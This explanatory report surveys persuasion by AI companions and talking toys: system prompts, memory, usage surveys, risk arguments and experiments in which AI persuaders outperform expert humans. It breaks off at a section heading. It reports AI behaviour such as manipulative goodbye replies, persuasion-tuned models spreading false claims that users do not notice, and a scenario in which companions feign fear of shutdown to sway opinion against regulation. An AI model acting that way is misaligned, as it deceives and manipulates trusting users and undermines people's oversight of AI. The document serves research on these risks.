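# Persuasion and manipulation by AI companions and talking toys

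## What AI companions and talking toys are, and what they know about their users

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing relationship as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. An AI toy is a toy, often a stuffed animal, that holds open-ended conversations by sending a child's speech to a language model. Both can hold long private conversations with people who come to trust them, and can keep notes on what those people say.

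That combination has started an argument about influence. Some writers expect companions to become unusually good at changing users' opinions and behaviour for whoever controls the products. Sceptics think the danger is overstated because minds are hard to change by any method. Others hold that exploiting a trusting relationship is wrong whether or not it changes anyone's opinion. The dispute depends partly on facts about how the products work, what they record, who uses them and how researchers measure persuasion.

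### How a companion works

Every AI companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text one fragment at a time. Developers then shape the model's behaviour with further training, called post-training, for example towards replies that people rate highly. In the usual design, the model does not change as a user talks to it and carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Each time a message arrives, the surrounding software assembles a block of text, feeds it to the model and shows the user what the model adds. Most of what makes a companion seem like a particular person who shares a past with the user comes from how the software assembles that text.

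The block opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. In a companion, these instructions set out the persona. One example in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) gives a character's life history, values and typical emotions, and tells the model not to mention being an AI. The prompt in *AUGUSTUS* (2025) reserves one space for the persona and another for facts about the user, and the model can rewrite both by issuing commands. It also describes the model's ability to edit its memory as "a key part of what makes you a sentient person", but a designer wrote that line, and it is not evidence that the model is sentient. An operator could add one sentence to the system prompt to make the companion favour a brand or a candidate.

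These products remember users by storing notes from earlier conversations, which the software feeds back to the model in later ones. The notes are necessary because a model can take in only so much text at once. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (Lee, 2024) describes several ways around this limit, including enlarging the amount of text a model can read and keeping an outside database from which the software retrieves whatever seems relevant. The companion in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) makes quick lookups during a chat. Once the user is inactive, it extracts lasting memories and a personality profile from the session and merges them with the existing ones, overwriting some entries.

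*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a research companion that a small group of people used for about a month in the workplace chat program Slack. Lita's persona was a child of upper-primary-school age who spoke casually, in one or two sentences. The software kept the last 20 turns of conversation and up to 100 facts about each user. Every reply also drew on eight entries from a running story about the character, and on the guesses about the user that the system rated most confident.

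Lita also messaged users first. Every three minutes, the software picked a trigger (the recent conversation, a stored memory or a "thought" of the character's own) and drafted a message. In a second call, a language model decided whether to send it, with instructions to hold back when in doubt. Messages had to be at least five minutes apart. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) describes unprompted contact as what separates companionship from passive response, but also as the feature most prone to overstepping. Unless users can control the frequency, topics and quiet hours, messages meant to show care become pestering. Unprompted contact also matters for persuasion because it lets the system choose when to start a conversation and what it is about.

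Lita was an experiment, and commercial products differ in the details, but memory is now an ordinary feature of mainstream assistants. According to the companies' own descriptions, collected in *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), ChatGPT refers back to recent conversations, and Meta AI can learn from a passing mention that someone is vegan and use that in later recipe suggestions.

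### How a toy differs

A talking toy adds a microphone and a loudspeaker to the same machinery. Speech-recognition software turns the child's voice into text, which goes over the internet to a model together with the persona and some of the earlier conversation. A synthetic voice then reads the model's reply aloud. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) documents these parts in ToyTalk, a research system that ran in a web browser and was never sold as a toy. Its model received the 12 most recent messages (six exchanges) and a running summary, written by a language model, of everything before them.

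Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll, used speech recognition, but *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) explains that it relied on constrained, task-specific software. Toys from newer companies such as Curio and Bondu run on language models similar to those in adult chatbots, so they can talk about nearly anything, but they also share those models' known faults, including false statements and unsuitable content. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Curio sells its stuffed animals for children as young as three.

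### What these systems can find out

*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) lists the information that companion apps may collect, including mood and behaviour, text, voice, personal preferences, and images or videos that users share. In a survey of American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), 39% said they had told an AI things they would not tell other people. One described arguments with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate, and another wrote of hiding depression from friends and family behind a fake smile. In the same group, 73% said they are open and honest when they chat with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that the conversations are private.

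Users also reveal things without deciding to. The times of their messages show when they wake, work and lie awake. Their complaints and anecdotes describe relatives, partners and colleagues who never agreed to appear in the companion's notes. A toy's microphone can also pick up the child's voice and other sounds in the room.

A social network logs what someone opens, how long they watch and whom they follow, but the reasons have to be inferred. It may register that a woman has begun watching videos about divorce at two in the morning. She might tell an AI companion that she has decided to leave, that she dreads telling her mother and that money is holding her back, and the companion can ask about anything she leaves out. Berrick and Gray expect a companion's inferences to grow more intimate the longer someone uses it, but they warn that some will be stereotypes, such as a guess that a user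 is poor because of where they live. The contrast has limits, since social networks also hold private messages and Meta offers chatbots inside its messaging apps. Only experiments can show whether this richer knowledge makes an argument more convincing.

### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use among American adults in the first half of 2026 range from 4% to 27%, mostly because pollsters counted different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about half used chatbots and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), puts use for companionship at 4%. These figures cover chatbots of every kind.

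The 27% comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's May poll and is a share of adult internet users. It includes anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, most commonly entertainment. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI for company when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the poll, questioned 1,000 people in the group and put the margin of error at 3.7 points, so the percentages within it are approximate. Some 11% of the group had used their chatbot to explore who or what to vote for, which bears directly on persuasion.

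Dedicated companion apps account for a small part of this use. In the May poll, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Browning cites worldwide totals of more than 40 million users for Replika and more than 25 million for Character.AI, but those numbers come from the business press and may include people who signed up once and left.

The most widely reported figure for teenagers comes from a 2025 study by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teens had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly (Dataconomy, *72 percent of US teens are now using AI companions*, 2025). The study counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions when teens used them for personal conversation. The 72% figure should still be treated with caution, because only 64% of teens told Pew that autumn that they used any chatbot for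 any purpose. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Pew survey, found that 16% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported that 9% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion app, compared with 59% who had used ChatGPT.

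The newest survey, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), includes younger children. Common Sense Media published it in October, and it covers 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoy AI "a lot". Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used a chatbot or companion. Because the survey does not separate chatbots from companions, it shows how early children start using these systems but gives little evidence of how many befriend one.

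British evidence is more limited. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) describes a survey of 750 people in which nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) reports that one in ten young people have had intimate or sexual interactions with AI companions.

The line between companion and assistant is also getting harder to draw. Knox and colleagues deliberately call any AI system a companion if it provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Personal agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for their users, blur the line further. Berrick and Gray describe Google's assistant drawing on a user's search history, and shopping agents that take screenshots of the user's browser. If such an agent also has a memory and a friendly manner, what users confide, click on and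 buy can all end up in one place.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person by the way it works, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. People use the word even more loosely in everyday speech. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of American language-model users say they have felt manipulated, but each respondent used their own definition.

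Researchers run randomised experiments to find out whether a chatbot changes people's minds. Suppose a team asks 1,000 people to rate, from 0 to 100, a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre. The team randomly assigns 500 of them to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other 500 to the same chatbot to talk about cooking. Then everyone rates the plan again. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. People who choose to spend their evenings with a companion differ from people who don't in ways nobody can fully list, and random assignment spreads those differences evenly between the groups, apart from chance variation.

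Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and afterwards the persuaded group averages 56 and the cooking group 51. The effect is 5 points rather than 6, because the cooking group rose by a point without hearing any argument. Researchers usually call this a percentage-point effect, and they use the same term for actions. If 12% of the persuaded group and 9% of the cooking group sign a petition, the effect is 3 percentage points, though a press release could truthfully call it a 33% increase in signatures.

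Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the cooking group. But on a question where answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations.

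With 500 people in each group, chance variation means the plausible range for the 5-point effect is about 2 to 8. If people's first and second ratings correlate strongly (at 0.8, say), adjusting for the first narrows that range to roughly 3 to 7. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread. Everyone may have moved 5 points, or one person in ten may have moved 50, which would be a very different finding for a companion with millions of users.

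What the experiment can show depends partly on the control conversation. Comparing the argument with a chat about cooking shows whether the argument had any effect. To learn whether a chatbot persuades better than a human, researchers need a control group that talks to a human. To learn whether memory helps, they need to give both groups the same chatbot, with the stored notes switched on for only one group. They also have to follow up weeks later, because a rating taken straight after the chat cannot show whether the change lasts. The invented experiment tests only overt persuasion, a conversation plainly devoted to changing someone's mind. Stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot slips arguments into talk about other things, needs a separate experiment.

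## The case that companions will be unusually effective persuaders

The idea that a friendly machine could change people's behaviour is older than today's language models. Liesl Yearsley was chief executive of Cognea from 2007 until IBM bought it in 2014. Other businesses used Cognea's platform to build tens of thousands of conversational agents, some of which worked as bankers, fitness coaches or companions. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* (2017), Yearsley described what she had learned from watching tens of millions of the agents' conversations.

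She had expected people to keep their distance from the automated assistants, but they talked to them for longer than they talked to human support staff who did the same job, and they volunteered their dreams, details of their love lives and even passwords. This happened whatever the agent's role, provided the software was sophisticated and adapted to the individual. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," she wrote. By her account, the company could double sales to a user, or increase the time people spent talking to an agent from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This troubled her enough that Cognea started building rules into its systems to keep the influence benign.

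This is Yearsley's own account, and she published no data to support it. She does not give the comparison behind the doubled sales, which could mean that two customers in a hundred bought something instead of one. The people who talked for an hour a day may have been a keen minority. When she wrote the article, she was developing agents that could form more human-like relationships, so she had a professional stake in the idea that such relationships are powerful. Still, Cognea's agents were crude by current standards, and if her account is even half right, the later arguments should be taken seriously.

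### Why time might be the missing ingredient

The fullest version of the case is *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. She drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also researches the risks of advanced AI, though she warns that he may not share her views. She begins by noting that most attempts at mass persuasion achieve very little, which at first seems to count against the case. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. The studies of propaganda she looked at mostly found small effects too, such as one or two percentage points of vote share.

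Barnes thinks brief exposure explains much of this. The propaganda in those studies often amounted to a few minutes of television a week, and a canvasser gets one short conversation on a doorstep. Campaigns cannot afford to give every voter hours of personal attention. Friends and partners give each other that attention, and she thinks they probably sway people far more than adverts do. A companion could give every user hours of attention, so it could have a very large effect on opinions without being any better at arguing than a human.

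Someone who talks to a companion for an hour a day spends 365 hours a year with it, and a canvasser would need about 2,200 ten-minute visits to match that. But nobody knows whether influence grows in proportion to time. Barnes concedes that data on the influence of friends and partners is hard to get, and one reason is that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them. Spouses also share a home and money, and they suffer if their advice is bad. If people listen to their spouses for those reasons, a companion may be less persuasive than a spouse even after as many hours of conversation.

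Companions could also have more influence on an election than spouses do, because a company could give a million companions the same opinion. Spouses push their partners in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out.

### What would count as a persuasive companion

Barnes set a benchmark for what she called a "companion bot". A developer creates a persona for a particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. The system meets the benchmark if there is roughly a 50% chance that, after some months, the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to keep talking to it. It must also affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its operator must have full control over the opinions it expresses.

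An operator can easily exert rough control over a companion's opinions by writing them into the system prompt. There is also some evidence on the bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who used AI companions and then gave 110 of them a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the way they perceived it had moved significantly closer to the way they perceived their own companions. This suggests that a bond does not depend on one particular product. But everyone in the study already used a companion, so it cannot show whether half of people in general would grow attached to one. Seeing a chatbot as a companion is also different from adopting its opinions, which is the part of the benchmark that matters most here.

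Barnes also described an "assistant bot", which gains influence through competence. It gives good answers about daily life, which users can check, so they come to trust it more than their friends on questions they cannot check. Eventually they let it summarise the news. Many people now use one product as both assistant and companion, so the two kinds of trust could build on each other.

Barnes's most demanding benchmark, "highly competent persuasion", involves an AI that has a realistic face and can show people fake sources. The researchers warn people beforehand that the AI may be lying, and it passes if about half of them still trust it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes argues that a few days would be enough because the system only has to bring people back before the effect wears off. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary companion. Unlike an advertiser, who needs a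 short message to leave a lasting impression, a companion can return to the subject every evening.

She also thought developers would find persuasion unusually easy to train. They could pay people to chat with a model and then ask them what they believe. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. She acknowledged that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe or act on later. Follow-up surveys would help, as would months of conversation with the same users, which a companion company gets from normal use of its product.

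Barnes estimated a 30% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce the companion bot at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave the assistant bot the same chance and highly competent persuasion 15%, but called the numbers "very made-up". Once AI could plan this way, she expected persuasion to be just one tool among many for a system that might be seeking power.

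### Who would use the influence, and for what

Barnes roughly estimates that the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital advertising and tens of billions on propaganda, so companies selling persuasion through companions would have plenty of customers. In her pessimistic scenario for 2026, companions are free to use, and marketers pay the companies that run them to promote particular brands through them. By 2031, the companies are also using companions for politics. When a government threatens regulation the companies don't want, the companions say they are afraid of being modified or shut down, and the public sympathizes and turns against the law.

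A companion could sway its user's view of a regulation without arguing about the regulation itself, by seeming distressed so that the user feels sorry for it. Companions could make this appeal as friends in millions of homes, which ordinary lobbyists can't do by buying adverts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, responded to the post by asking GPT-3, a language model, for its opinion on such regulation. In five attempts it supported regulation twice, opposed it twice and got confused once. He suspected that companies would not need to instruct their chatbots. Once people were publicly discussing chatbots that feared being shut down, some chatbots would start talking that way, and training would reinforce it if users responded well. Five attempts with an old model are very weak evidence, and they don't test whether what a chatbot says would persuade anyone.

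Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine more ordinary uses in *Artificial Influence*. A user tells a virtual partner that they are hungry and asks what to get for dinner, and the partner suggests a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. In another example, the user has just watched an election debate, and the partner asks what they thought of it, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. Unlike a television advert, which makes the same attack on every viewer, the companion can pick the doubt that this voter is most likely to share.

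They also give several reasons why AI might persuade better than a dedicated human. A model can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It does not get tired or lose patience, so it can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them every few months, whereas an AI can check in as often as is useful and adjust its approach using what worked on other patients. If it plays the role of a mental health professional, people may trust its answers more than they should.

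Microsoft designed Xiaoice, a companion it launched in China in 2014, to maximise the number of conversational turns in each session. According to the company's own research, it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. This is good evidence that a companion can hold someone's attention, though it does not show that the attention changes their views.

On the other hand, Burtell and Woodside point out that AI lacks body language and firsthand experience, whereas a person who recommends a restaurant has tasted the food. Many people distrust new technology and the companies that control it. People also tend to conform to the views of those around them, but they may feel no such pressure in a private chat with a machine. Some of these disadvantages have shrunk since 2023. Toys and many chatbots now speak aloud. Burtell and Woodside noted that Replika lacked memory,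 which has since become common. Distrust of the company behind the product could still be an obstacle.

### How large a threat its proponents think it is

Although her scenarios are alarming, Barnes guessed that persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" as a threat than alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, potentially with catastrophic results. That estimate treats persuasion as a separate problem, and she added that it might be equally reasonable to expect persuasion across society to play a significant part in a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios. She was comparing threats to humanity's future, so her estimates don't rule out serious smaller harms, such as a companion talking lonely people into bad purchases.

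She gave reasons to doubt that strong persuasion is possible at all. Evolution should have left people hard to manipulate, and MKUltra, a secret American research programme on mind control, had little success. She also thought past fears about declining public reasoning had usually been wrong, including the fear that social media increases polarisation, and that this one should therefore meet a higher standard of evidence. Her own scenarios for 2026 have held up fairly well. In the optimistic one, perhaps 5% of people used romantic chatbots, while in the pessimistic one, 30% of young single people talked regularly to a companion. This year's surveys put companionship use at 4% to 5% of American adults, which looks closer to the optimistic scenario, though they do not report figures for young single people separately.

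One reader replied to the post that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities and neglected more ordinary ones. The reader gave an example with invented numbers, in which AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and helps journalists, campaigners and governments write and target their material. An hour a week of partisan content that used to move people two percentile points along the political spectrum might then move them four. The reader thought such a world would be very dangerous even if nobody befriended a chatbot.

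In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a fictional history of the following five years, campaigns use polling to train models that shift opinion, and developers reward chatbots partly for convincing users to hold "better views". Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked him how the story had held up. Much of it had, but on propaganda he said, "I think I basically missed this." There had been some, though less than he feared. He added that he was enormously uncertain, because the people running bot farms do not publish their results.

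The prediction he got wrong was mainly about propaganda and online censorship, so it counts against the reader's scenario more than against Barnes's argument about companions. Still, it shows how easily a forecaster who is right about the technology can make plausible but premature predictions about AI and public opinion.

### The argument in five premises

Between them, these writers rely on five claims. The argument depends heavily on the claim that talking to an AI can persuade people. It depends less on the claim that personal data makes an AI more persuasive, since even without that effect, companions might still be influential because of the time people spend with them.

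1. Conversation with an AI changes what people believe and do. This would be in trouble if large randomised experiments found that a chatbot's arguments had no effect. Effects that vanished within weeks would also weaken it, though less than they would weaken the case for adverts, because a companion can keep returning to a subject.

2. Personal data makes the persuasion stronger. Burtell and Woodside say persuasion works best when it is personal, but the figures they cite come from consumer research, in which 78% of customers said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. That is a report of shopping preferences and does not measure persuasion. The premise would look wrong if switching on a chatbot's stored notes made it no more persuasive, in a trial large enough to detect a modest difference.

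3. An emotional bond and long hours make it stronger still. This is what sets companions apart from any other chatbot, and several writers lean on it. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) trace new risks of persuasion to reciprocal exchange and prolonged interaction. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that future systems could be more persuasive than almost any human, while noting that rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship do not exist. Design can certainly affect how people see a chatbot: in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a relationship-seeking AI moved users' view of it about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", though on average they still considered it more of a tool. To find out whether that makes people easier to persuade, researchers could randomly assign them to several weeks with either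 a warm companion or a businesslike one, and then have both make the same argument. The premise would suffer if the warm companion did no better.

4. The people who control companions have reason to use this influence. They clearly have reason to keep users talking, and De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, documented manipulative replies from companion apps when users tried to say goodbye. Selling products or political views through a companion is riskier, because users might leave in disgust. If companies that tried it lost more in subscriptions than they earned from sponsors, the commercial motive would largely disappear. The political motive already looks weaker than Barnes feared. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI companies are probably hedging their bets between political factions, and that he does not think they are secretly steering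 their users.

5. Users cannot easily notice the influence or resist it. American regulators let advertisers get away with boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers recognise them as sales talk. Burtell and Woodside suspect that people would take the same boast more seriously from an assistant they trust, and they doubt that labelling a system as AI would be enough to protect anyone. The premise would fail if users could reliably tell a steered companion from a neutral one, or if telling them who had paid for a recommendation removed its effect. It would not fail just because nobody had caught a company doing it. Kokotajlo's point to Collier was that a competent operator would give the model only "a very slight tilt", which would be hard to find in any single reply and might show up only as a change in the users. But a lack of evidence is also exactly what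 one would see if no company were doing it, so the test has to be an experiment in which the researchers do the steering themselves and know which users received it.

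## How persuasive conversational AI is compared with people

Every version of the case depends on conversation with an AI changing what people believe and do. Until recently, the evidence comparing AI with human persuaders was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no consistent difference between the two. Results varied widely, and much of the variation seemed to come from how the experiments were set up. For example, back-and-forth conversation persuaded more than a single message, and health topics produced stronger effects than politics. Larger experiments have since given a much clearer answer, at least for arguments in text.

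### AI against champions and canvassers

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and registered their plans for each before collecting data. In three of the experiments, paid participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for the control group, an AI that talked about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, participants rated the proposal again. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

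The researchers compared the AI with skilled persuaders as well as ordinary people. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they used the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

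The AI beat all of them:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these leads. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Even the most persuasive human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 13.9 for the AI.

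The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Yet their effect grew by only a point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment each time, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 for the uncoached debaters comes from a calculation that pools the AI's results across experiments.)

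### Why the AI won

A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead over the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. The estimated difference fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

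The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants' ratings are consistent with this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, while its scores for making people feel understood and being enjoyable to talk to fell about half as much.

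This is good evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims can't fully explain the results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. The restricted AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else in their messages made up the difference. The restriction also changed length, delay and number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Even if the number of claims matters, nobody knows quite why. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

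The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at spotting the false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This supports the premise that users cannot easily notice or resist this kind of influence, though people might be better at noticing a sales pitch than a false fact.

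### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

An earlier and much larger set of experiments had already suggested that the number of claims helps explain how persuasive AI is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more than the message did.

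Bigger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The team also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two freely available models, which had averaged 7.3 without it. The smaller of the two went from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models that their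 developers had already trained extensively. Training the freely available models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no detectable difference.

Barnes predicted that developers would find persuasion easy to train, and imagined them buying 30 million conversations to do it. This experiment used about one five-hundredth as many and produced moderate gains. A companion company already has a huge supply of conversations, though it would need a way to learn what users believed before and after them.

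Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt, which took even fewer resources to change. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. Information about the individual user added less than half a point. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. These techniques are much closer to how a companion talks than a stream of statistics is. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they may still work well for humans, and that AI may be bad at them because people see it as less empathetic. Participants had also only just met the chatbot, so a user who has confided in a companion for months might respond differently.

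Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who began by disagreeing, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

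An operator could therefore end up with a dishonest companion without intending to. Rewarding the model only for changing minds might also lead it to produce more falsehoods, and users would be unlikely to complain about falsehoods they did not notice.

### Getting people to act

Most of these results concern opinions, but the fourth of the 2026 experiments used real money. Canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to persuade people by text to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, with instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p. The AI got more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to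 talk to.

The comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage somewhat, because canvassers are used to talking to people, not typing. The software also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or starting a reply before their partner had finished. Still, the AI had three times the canvassers' effect, on a cause their firm knew well.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In the persuasive conversations, a chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations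 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The approaches that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. The two effects could still be related, because with only 15 combinations, the true correlation in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere between about -0.5 and 0.5. The result for factual argument is stronger evidence of a difference. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping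 people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The chatbot only needed to prompt these supporters to sign, because they already agreed with the petition.

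For companions, this may be the more important finding. Someone who tells a companion that they care about animals, or that they keep meaning to change banks, reveals what they could be pushed to do. The companion could then offer to help them plan it, which takes a sentence or two and feels like friendly support. The petition experiments did not test a companion, and signing a petition takes little effort, so they are weak evidence for the same effect on a vote or a large purchase. But measuring only opinions would have missed much of the influence they found.

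### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the team that ran the contests with human experts collected new ratings from 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the money experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give, and no detectable effect remained.

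An effect of 1.9 points is small, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, many months earlier. Because the effect lasted that long, it is also less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, a common worry about such experiments. Few people would keep doing that for most of a year.

A modest average effect may also hide a large effect on some people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message, not just at the start and end. About half barely changed their opinion. The others shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back before the conversation ended. The sample was small, with 84 people in this analysis.

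A companion could keep bringing the subject up, but the experiments can't show whether later conversations would persuade the user further, restore an effect that had faded, or just annoy them.

### From a paid text chat to a companion

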